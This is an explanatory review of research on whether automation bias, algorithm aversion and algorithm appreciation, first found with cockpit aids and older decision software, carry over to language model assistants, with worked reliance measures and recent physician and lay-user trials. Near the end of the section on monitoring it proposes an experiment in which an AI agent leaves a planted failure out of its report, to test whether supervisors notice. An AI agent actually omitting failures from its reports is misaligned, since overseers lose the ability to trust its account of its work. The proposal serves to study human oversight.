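# Whether findings on earlier decision aids and chatbots carry over to language models

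## What did the earlier research study, and when does a finding carry over?

Research on how people respond to machines that warn, advise or converse goes back several decades, and its best-known findings predate language models. Much of it concerns decision aids, which give a recommendation, forecast or alarm for one defined task, such as a cockpit warning system or a program that suggests a diagnosis. Other studies concern scripted chatbots, which answer from written rules or stored replies. Language model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer in free text on almost any subject. Researchers still use the older findings to predict how people will treat these assistants, but how far those findings apply is unsettled. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, call it unclear to what extent work on conventional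 algorithms extends to modern systems. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) left the same question open for tasks without a correct answer.

### The older research and its machines

Reliance on automation became a research subject in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. They had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automated aids could mislead them. The bias causes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on wrong automated advice.

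*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a laboratory version with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that displayed messages about events in a corner of the screen and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid gave no message for six and a wrong directive for six more. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that every other instrument was always accurate. Students with the aid missed more of the six unreported events than students without it. The aid did one narrow job, and students could check it by glancing at a gauge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts how researchers later took the idea from aviation into clinical software.

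Other psychologists studied how much weight people give to a machine's judgment when they are free to ignore it. In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then gives a final estimate. The advice is often just a number labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. *Me vs. the machine?* lists stock price prediction and song ranking among the tasks. The results are mixed, according to *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported algorithm aversion, in which people gave a machine's judgment less weight than a person's even when the machine's was at least as good. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave a judgment more weight when it came from a machine than when the same judgment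 came from a person.

Research on social responses to computers began by studying manners rather than accuracy. Its central claim, "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers without thinking. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass set it out in a 1996 book. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) summarizes the claim and says people respond this way even when they know the machine is not human. In *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, Bie, Wang and Long (2026) describe people as transferring rules from their dealings with each other. The computers studied were desktop machines that displayed prepared text. The chatbots of the period were not much more capable. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1966 program, picked out keywords in a typed sentence and returned a stock phrase or the user's own words turned into a question.

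### The measures

Four numbers recur in this literature. Weight of advice applies when the answer is a quantity:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, reads advice of 300 and settles on 230. They moved 30 of the 100 beans towards the advice, so the weight they gave it is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person did not move, and 1 means that they moved all the way to the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average near 0.3 is typical of advice experiments. It adds that a weight of 0.5 would generally be rational when the advice is well meant and independent of the first estimate.

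The formula can give values above 1 or below 0. A final guess of 320 beans gives 1.2, and a final guess of 180 gives −0.2. If the first guess was already 300, the same as the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers commonly reset values above 1 to 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* did, on the grounds that nobody has reason to give advice more than its full weight. Such values are rare, at about 6% of cases in the literature, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that resetting them can hide how strongly the advice influenced people. An average can also hide differences between individuals, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out, citing earlier work. For example, the average is 0.3 if seven people ignore the advice and three adopt it outright. The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was right, so a weight of 0.8 could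 reflect either good judgment or over-reliance.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed a pair of measures that take the quality of advice into account when answers are either right or wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. To distinguish either from mere agreement, the experimenter must record what the person thought before seeing the advice. The table gives 40 invented decisions by one person.

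| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 15 | neither measure |
| right | wrong | right | 6 | relative self-reliance, as a success |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | relative self-reliance, as a failure |
| wrong | right | right | 5 | relative AI reliance, as a success |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | relative AI reliance, as a failure |
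| wrong | wrong | wrong | 7 | neither measure |

Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Here it is 5/10, or 0.5. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Here it is 6/8, or 0.75. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

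The two scores have to be read together, because only a sum above 1 is a sign that someone can tell right advice from wrong. Anyone who switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong will have scores that add up to 1. For example, someone who follows all the advice scores 1 and 0, someone who ignores it all scores 0 and 1, and someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores about 0.5 on both.

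That check changes how to interpret the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the measures. Their 200 online recruits judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a narrow text classifier. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But participants switched to the classifier's answer in 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 28% of those where it was wrong, so they were reluctant to switch in general and barely distinguished good advice from bad. They also had little reason to trust the classifier, because although it was 86% accurate in general, the experimenters had picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half.

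Effect size d puts a difference between two groups on a common scale:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If people with an alarm miss three faults on average, people without it miss two, and the standard deviation is two faults, then d is 0.5. In a more varied group with a standard deviation of four, the same one-fault difference gives a d of 0.25. A smaller d in a newer study therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weaker effect. Anthis and colleagues let people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. They planned for a d of 0.3, which they equated with a difference of about five cents. That implies a standard deviation near 17 cents, so the three-cent gap they found between the bids of people who had seen one error and people who had seen three gives a d just under 0.2.

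### How language model assistants differ

The most visible difference is the form of the answer. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts the bounded predictions of earlier decision support with the open-ended claims, summaries and analyses of generative AI, which users may take into their own reasoning. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that free text can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. This makes the measures above hard to apply, because they require a verifiable answer and a moment when the person accepts or rejects it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) examines a case that has neither, in which a student and an assistant produce an essay together over many exchanges.

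A second difference is that people can converse with an assistant and argue with it, which they could not do with a cockpit alarm. Skitka could show every student the same message at the same moment. An assistant's advice depends on the question, so two participants with the same problem may receive different advice. Anthis and colleagues note that users must now work out how to phrase a request, and that when the output is bad, they may not know whether they or the tool caused the problem.

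Language model assistants also differ from older software in when they give reasons. The older software typically proposed a decision directly from input data, a pattern that *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) calls recommendation-centric. Explanations were an extra that experimenters gave to one group and withheld from another. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, highlighted the words that had influenced their classifier. An assistant normally gives reasons with its answer, whether or not the user asks, so people no longer ordinarily see the bare recommendation that served as the control condition in many older experiments.

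Language models also handle a wider range of tasks than the earlier aids did. Skitka's aid monitored gauges and a map. It was right 94% of the time, and a student could in principle learn that figure and act on it. No single figure describes the accuracy of a general-purpose system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes performance as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones. A user who has learned to trust an assistant's code therefore still knows little about how reliable its medical advice is.

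The last difference is users' prior experience. Skitka's students first used the monitoring aid in the laboratory, where they had two five-minute practice runs, and Schemmer and colleagues' participants had two practice reviews. An experimenter could assume that people arrived knowing nothing about the machine, and could tell them what to expect. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Participants drawn from these users bring habits and opinions formed on products that have since changed.

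Some uses of an assistant resemble the use of earlier decision aids more than others do. A doctor who asks an assistant to choose among four diagnoses and reads only the first line is close to the situation of someone using a decision aid in the 1990s, while a teenager who talks to an assistant every evening is in a very different one.

### What can carry over

"The finding holds for language models" can mean at least five things, and Skitka's report happens to touch on all of them.

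The least demanding claim is that some people will act on an assistant's wrong advice even though they had the means to know better. How often they do so is a separate question. Skitka's students followed 3.9 of the six wrong directives on average, but we can infer little from that about how often a dermatologist will follow a wrong answer from a language model. A third kind of claim is about the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. Skitka varied factors such as the reliability of the automation and the risk of acting on it, using written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear plant.

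The scenarios also helped separate two possible causes. People may never look at the other instruments, or they may look and then discount what they see. Skitka also tried three remedies, which were a second crew member, different training and a prompt to verify the automation's advice.

A remedy carries over when the cause it acts on is still present, and the size of the effect is a poor guide to whether it is. Suppose people follow wrong advice from an assistant exactly as often as the students followed the aid. The cause could still be new, because a chat window has no gauge beside it and checking an answer may take half an hour. A reminder to verify would then do little, because forgetfulness isn't what stops people from checking. An effect may also shrink to a third of its old size, and the old remedy may still work.

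In the diagram experiment, the main earlier finding carried over, but the expected effect of task difficulty may not have. Anthis and colleagues found, as older work would predict, that people bid less for an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. Older work also suggested that errors on easy tasks should do more damage than errors on hard ones, but the bids barely differed on that point (23 cents against 25). The earlier studies had asked people how accurate they thought a system was, whereas Anthis and colleagues relied mainly on what people would pay. When they looked instead at how much participants' stated expectations of AI had changed, easy errors did more harm. The effect of difficulty may have failed to carry over, or it may hold for opinions but not for spending.

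### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers can test whether a finding carries over by repeating the old design with a language model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did so with 46 physicians, who answered multiple-choice dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. On the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, relative AI reliance was 64% (110 of 171 cases) and relative self-reliance was 65% (31 of 48). These add up to 129%, well above 100%, so the physicians did distinguish between correct and incorrect advice.

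Comparing the 64% with the 30% from the hotel reviews does not show that the language model caused the difference, because the studies also differed in other ways. The participants were physicians instead of online recruits, they started from 71% accuracy instead of about 55%, and the advice came with citations and was right far more often than half the time. Repeating an earlier design can show that an effect occurs with a new system, but not that the system changed the size of the effect, because no one in the experiment used the old system. It also limits the study to uses that fit the earlier design, here a single question with a fixed set of answers and a first attempt made alone.

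A direct comparison removes much of that doubt. The experimenter assigns people at random to an older decision aid or a language model, with the same task and measures, so that a difference in behaviour must come from the systems. But the systems differ in fluency, reasons and dialogue all at once, and in accuracy too unless the experimenter has matched it, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference. One solution is to change only one feature. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) kept to the familiar fake-review task but included a condition in which ChatGPT wrote a short explanation for the verdict. Direct comparisons are limited to tasks that the older system can do. They also can't recreate the experience of users in 1999, because people who try an old-style aid today have already used a chatbot. Some useful comparisons are still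 missing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The remaining option is to pool studies from many years and look for a trend. Some measures have plenty of studies to pool. For example, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* covers 129 independent samples. Pooling shows whether a result holds across laboratories, which a single experiment cannot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

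A trend over time is much harder to interpret, because the system, the users, the tasks and the measures all change together. A change in the measures alone can produce a trend. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten scored every final answer against the advice, as earlier work usually did. Another ten used the approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which excludes cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. In the 40 invented decisions above, the person followed wrong advice in 9 of 15 cases (60%) by the older scoring, but in 2 of 8 (25%) by the newer one. The physicians' results also depend on the denominator. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of all 736 decisions (3%), but in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the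 advice was wrong (35%).

A chart of such figures by year could therefore show over-reliance falling by half even if no one's behaviour had changed. Statistical adjustment can help correct for changes in measures or types of participant, but only if some studies from each period used each one. It can almost never correct for changes in the system itself, because no study from before about 2018 tested anything like a present-day assistant.

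## Do people still follow automated advice when it is wrong?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that physicians and lay users accept wrong answers from language models, much as pilots and students accepted wrong messages from cockpit software in the 1990s. It is less clear whether people now do so more often, or for the same reasons. The older findings on omission errors are harder to apply to an assistant that answers only when someone asks.

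### The classic experiments

In Skitka's laboratory flights, students with a monitoring aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report (2.44 of six on average). Students without the aid missed 3% of them (0.18 of six), so having the aid made people less watchful. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student ignored all six wrong directives, and 23% followed all six. The 65% has no comparison group because students without the aid received no directives. In a second experiment, in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs, the rates were lower, at 31% for missed events and 54% for wrong directives.

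In the first experiment, the students estimated that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who made more errors tended to say that the aid helped them respond accurately and let them off-load responsibility. Students with the aid did respond more accurately overall, getting 89 of the 100 events right, compared with 84 for students without it.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose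 a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed such errors to people using automated cues instead of actively looking for information.

In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that people miss a machine's errors because, when busy, they shift attention from what the machine is handling to tasks they must do by hand, such as the joystick task Skitka's students had. Attention can also fail when people do look. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which participants had opened enough information to see that the software was wrong but still made the error. It adds that more accurate automation increases the bias, making people even less likely to catch the remaining failures.

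In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the evidence on software that supports clinical decisions. They noted that most research found better performance overall, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors the software could introduce. Rosbach and colleagues report that, in studies from the review, clinicians abandoned a correct judgment for the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely.

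The clinical rate of 6% to 11% isn't directly comparable with Skitka's 65%, because Skitka counted only the events with a wrong directive, while the clinical rate also depends on how often the software erred and how often the clinician was right to begin with. When researchers look only at cases with wrong advice, clinicians can do as badly as the students. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

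### Physicians with a language model

Qazi and colleagues looked for the same weakness with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered writing prompts and evaluating output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician.

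Under the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

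These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and the second group received wrong recommendations in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's top-diagnosis score on the cases with wrong recommendations was about 62%. Wrong recommendations still misled physicians who had completed twenty hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped at all, since every participant had taken it.

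In the trial, physicians diagnosed less accurately with wrong AI advice than with right AI advice. There was no group without AI, so the 14-point difference may combine harm from the wrong advice with benefit from the right advice.

The study also had no group using an older decision aid, so it cannot show that language models cause more deference than earlier tools. Aviation Today reports an experiment that did compare an older and a newer aid, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. A similar medical study would give some physicians GPT-4o and others a conventional diagnostic program, with the same errors in both.

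Comparing results across studies is a poor substitute for a direct comparison. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following its wrong advice. The drop is close to the 14.0 points in Pakistan, but the two studies used different cases, errors and comparison groups.

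### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, including some who worked without AI. They adapted questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

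In the first experiment, 121 participants answered seven such questions alone, and another 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

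Participants without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Nearly two-thirds of that gap of about 40 points came from correct answers helping participants, and only 14 points came from wrong answers misleading them. The gap in the physicians' trial may be a similar mixture of help and harm.

The 80% overstates how many people the assistant misled, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway. Unlike Chanda and colleagues, Shaw and Nave did not record participants' first answers before they saw any advice, so their data can't separate the participants whom the assistant misled from those who already had the same wrong answer in mind. A comparison with participants without AI is fairer. They got 46% of the questions right, while participants who consulted the assistant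 and received a wrong answer got at most 20% of those questions right. Some of that difference could arise because people consult an assistant about the questions they find hardest.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident. Participants with it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the later experiments, neither time pressure nor a combination of payment and feedback removed the basic pattern.

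Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They see it as a general disposition to stop reasoning and depend on the machine, whereas they treat automation bias as a matter of specific errors. The results of the first experiment don't require the new concept. Accepting a wrong answer that one could have checked is a commission error, which is already a recognised form of automation bias. A high rate of acceptance doesn't show that people stopped thinking, because some may have read the explanation and found it convincing.

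Averaged over right and wrong advice, participants with access to the assistant got about 51% of the questions right, five percentage points more than those without it. The assistant helped even though it was wrong half the time, because its wrong answers often replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave also acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

### Students, specialists and working clinics

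Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot advice without planted errors. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, they had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy rose overall, but while it improved for 65 students, it fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. Hayden and colleagues concluded that students could not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. That fits automation bias, but the 26 students who got worse are weak evidence for it. The researchers describe no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, and some students would probably have done worse on a second attempt anyway.

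Expertise seems to give some protection with language models, as it did for the radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which radiology residents read written breast-imaging cases with a language model's risk estimates. More advanced training was associated with far less automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the study had only 20 residents, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

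The bias also persists with current decision aids that are not language models. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an image-analysis program. The program improved their performance overall, but they abandoned a correct judgment for the program's wrong one at a rate of about 7%, which is within the range that Goddard and colleagues' review found more than a decade earlier. A time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent.

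*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics. A classifier given physicians' notes did little better than chance at distinguishing consultations that had the chatbot's help from those that did not. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, although the laboratory results might lead one to expect that they would. It is weaker evidence about what physicians do when an assessment is wrong, because copying and independent judgment would produce much the same notes if the chatbot usually reached the conclusion that a physician would have reached alone.

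The laboratory experiments have the opposite weakness, because they contain so many errors. The assistant was wrong on about half of the questions in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and half of the recommendations given to the flawed-advice group in Qazi and colleagues' experiment contained errors. An assistant that errs less often will do less damage in total. But if the prescribing research applies here, people will be less likely to notice each error, so they might follow wrong advice at a higher rate in everyday use than they did in these experiments.

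### Monitoring and consulting

Commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice, carry over from the older research almost unchanged. The main difference is that people choose when to consult an assistant, whereas cockpit messages appear unasked. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on 53% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, and they gave that answer in 80% of those cases, so they followed its wrong advice on about 42% of these questions. Being able to choose limits the damage, but perhaps not on difficult questions, where people are likely to ask for help and are least able to spot a mistake.

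Findings on omission errors carry over less readily to chat assistants. Skitka's aid monitored for events and reported them, so the students could take the absence of a message to mean that nothing had happened. Someone who opens a chat window has already noticed something to ask about. Nobody expects an assistant to warn them about a patient whom nobody has mentioned to it, so they have no reason to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is fine.

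People may still miss things because they don't think to ask, or because they treat an incomplete answer as complete. A physician might consider only the diagnoses on an assistant's list when the right one is missing, or a tenant might rely on a lease summary that leaves out the penalty clause. Of the two, relying on an incomplete answer is closer to the old omission error, because the person again assumes that what the system has not mentioned does not matter.

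To measure such errors, researchers would need a set of things that people normally notice and a group without the aid to confirm that they do, as Skitka had. Qazi and colleagues gave physicians credit for next steps and for evidence against a diagnosis, where such errors could appear. But their main result combines all the points into a single score, so it does not separate what physicians overlooked from what they wrongly accepted.

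The attention account carries over only in part. It fits people who are steering an aircraft while a machine monitors the gauges, but Shaw and Nave's participants had one question and no other task. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found automation bias in people with a single task, and that the difficulty of checking the output may be part of the cause. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and colleagues also suggested explanations that do not depend on a second task: people take the path of least effort, they make less effort when they share a job with a computer, as they do in a group, and they treat the computer as an authority. All of these could apply to someone reading an answer in a chat window, and experiments with language models have not yet distinguished between them.

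AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could put people back in the role of monitors. Like Skitka's students, someone who leaves an agent to work for several hours has other things to do and may take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well. This prediction is based on the structure of the task rather than on measurements.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank answers to 315 clinical cases from a model that could search the literature and use calculators, the same model without those tools, and GPT-4o. The physicians ranked the tool-using model first in 49% of cases, including some in which its answer was wrong. However, they judged finished answers and did not supervise an agent at work. To test whether omission errors return, researchers could plant a failure partway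 through an agent's task, have the agent leave it out of its report, and count how many supervisors notice. A comparison group would oversee the same work without receiving any reports.

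## Do people still prefer a person's judgment to a machine's?

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's judgment when it is better than a person's. Before language models, some experiments found this reluctance and others found a preference for machines. The results depended mostly on what participants had seen and what they were choosing between. In experiments with language models, people have generally given the model's advice about as much weight as a person's, and sometimes more. Resistance is still common when researchers ask whether an AI should make a decision by itself, and in Switzerland it grew after the release of ChatGPT.

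### Abandoning a forecast model

In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) asked participants to act as business school admissions officers and use data from past applications to forecast how well each student had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. In the first experiment, some of the 361 participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts and saw how their own compared, and the rest saw either both or neither. Everyone then chose whether to earn money from their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

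Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts, the model's were off by 23 percentiles on average and their own by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They also rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

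Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The pattern also appeared when participants chose between betting on the model and betting on another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment cannot be the whole explanation. Pride may still play a part, because people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own.

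Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 participants, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had watched the model expected about 15. The true figure was about six. But people who had watched the model were wrong to turn to their own forecasts instead, which were exactly right for only about two states. Watching the model could also have only a modest effect on people's choices. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

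### Giving an algorithm more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people advice and measured how far they moved toward it, instead of asking for an all-or-nothing choice. On this measure, called weight of advice, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. The researchers told some of them that the estimate was the average from earlier participants, and told the others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. Weight of advice was 0.45 when participants thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people (d = 0.42).

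The same preference for algorithmic advice appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how one person would rate another as a potential date. Logg and colleagues asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and the researchers expected participants to prefer advice from a person. The preference for algorithms weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

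These results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, who compared people who had seen a model's errors with people who had not. Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to identical advice from two sources, without first showing them either source's mistakes. The results agree where the designs overlap. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's 2015 experiments who had no experience of the model chose it more often than they chose a person. Later writers nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

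Whether people prefer a machine's judgment also depends on whether they are comparing it with their own, a stranger's, a crowd's or an expert's. Logg's participants gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice a weight of 0.30. Both are below 0.5, so participants stayed closer to their own first guess whichever source they had. Someone who weights advice this way may value an algorithm above other people and still bet on their own judgment when allowed only one.

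### Tasks that seem to need a human

In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported that people were less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks than for objective ones, based on four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, their summary of the work, they explain that people believe machines can use logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where humans use either.

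How subjective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports a test of two Facebook ads for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the ad claiming that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose a date than on a neutral ad. A click shows interest rather than reliance on the advice, but the result suggests that people's reluctance to use algorithms for subjective tasks is not fixed.

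Logg's dating experiment complicates this account, because people gave an algorithm more weight even when judging romantic attraction. This may be because her participants were predicting someone else's rating, which has a right answer, and the alternative was the opinion of strangers. A person choosing their own date has no right answer to predict and may trust their own feelings or a friend's advice.

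Medical care is one of the areas where people have most consistently resisted machine judgment. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use care from an automated provider and would pay less for it. The researchers traced this to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI supported a human doctor's decision instead of replacing it.

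An assistant that asks about symptoms and refers back to the answers may seem less likely to overlook a patient's circumstances than a program that returns a score. If so, patients should be less resistant to language models. That prediction follows from the 2019 findings, but Longoni and colleagues did not test it.

### Advice from language models

An early experiment with a language model found no clear preference either way. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (April 2023), Zhang had 118 Berkeley students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. They divided their confidence among four possible answers, saw advice and then revised the division. All the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but Zhang told some students it came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert". The weight of advice was the share of the remaining distance to certainty that a student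 moved. Someone who raised their confidence in the advised answer from 40% to 70%, halfway to 100%, gave the advice a weight of 0.5.

The label had no significant effect. Among students who saw no written justification, the chatbot label added 0.03 to the weight of the advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.14. The interval is consistent with a mild aversion or with a preference nearly as large as the 0.15 that Logg and colleagues found. But Logg's participants compared an algorithm with ordinary people, so matching an expert is a fairly good result for a chatbot.

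Zhang's students would have scored better if they had trusted the advice more, whichever label it carried. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from other people, so under-reliance on an AI is not enough to show algorithm aversion. Only a comparison with a human adviser can distinguish distrust of machines from attachment to one's own opinion.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, did find that people gave more weight to ChatGPT's advice than to another person's. In a laboratory experiment in Osaka, students estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much GPT-2, an early language model, had generated. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or from another student, and could revise their own. Unlike Logg and colleagues, Fu and Hanaki did not keep the advice the same for both sources, and ChatGPT's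 estimates were more accurate than the students'. People might also reasonably expect a language model to excel at detecting machine-written text.

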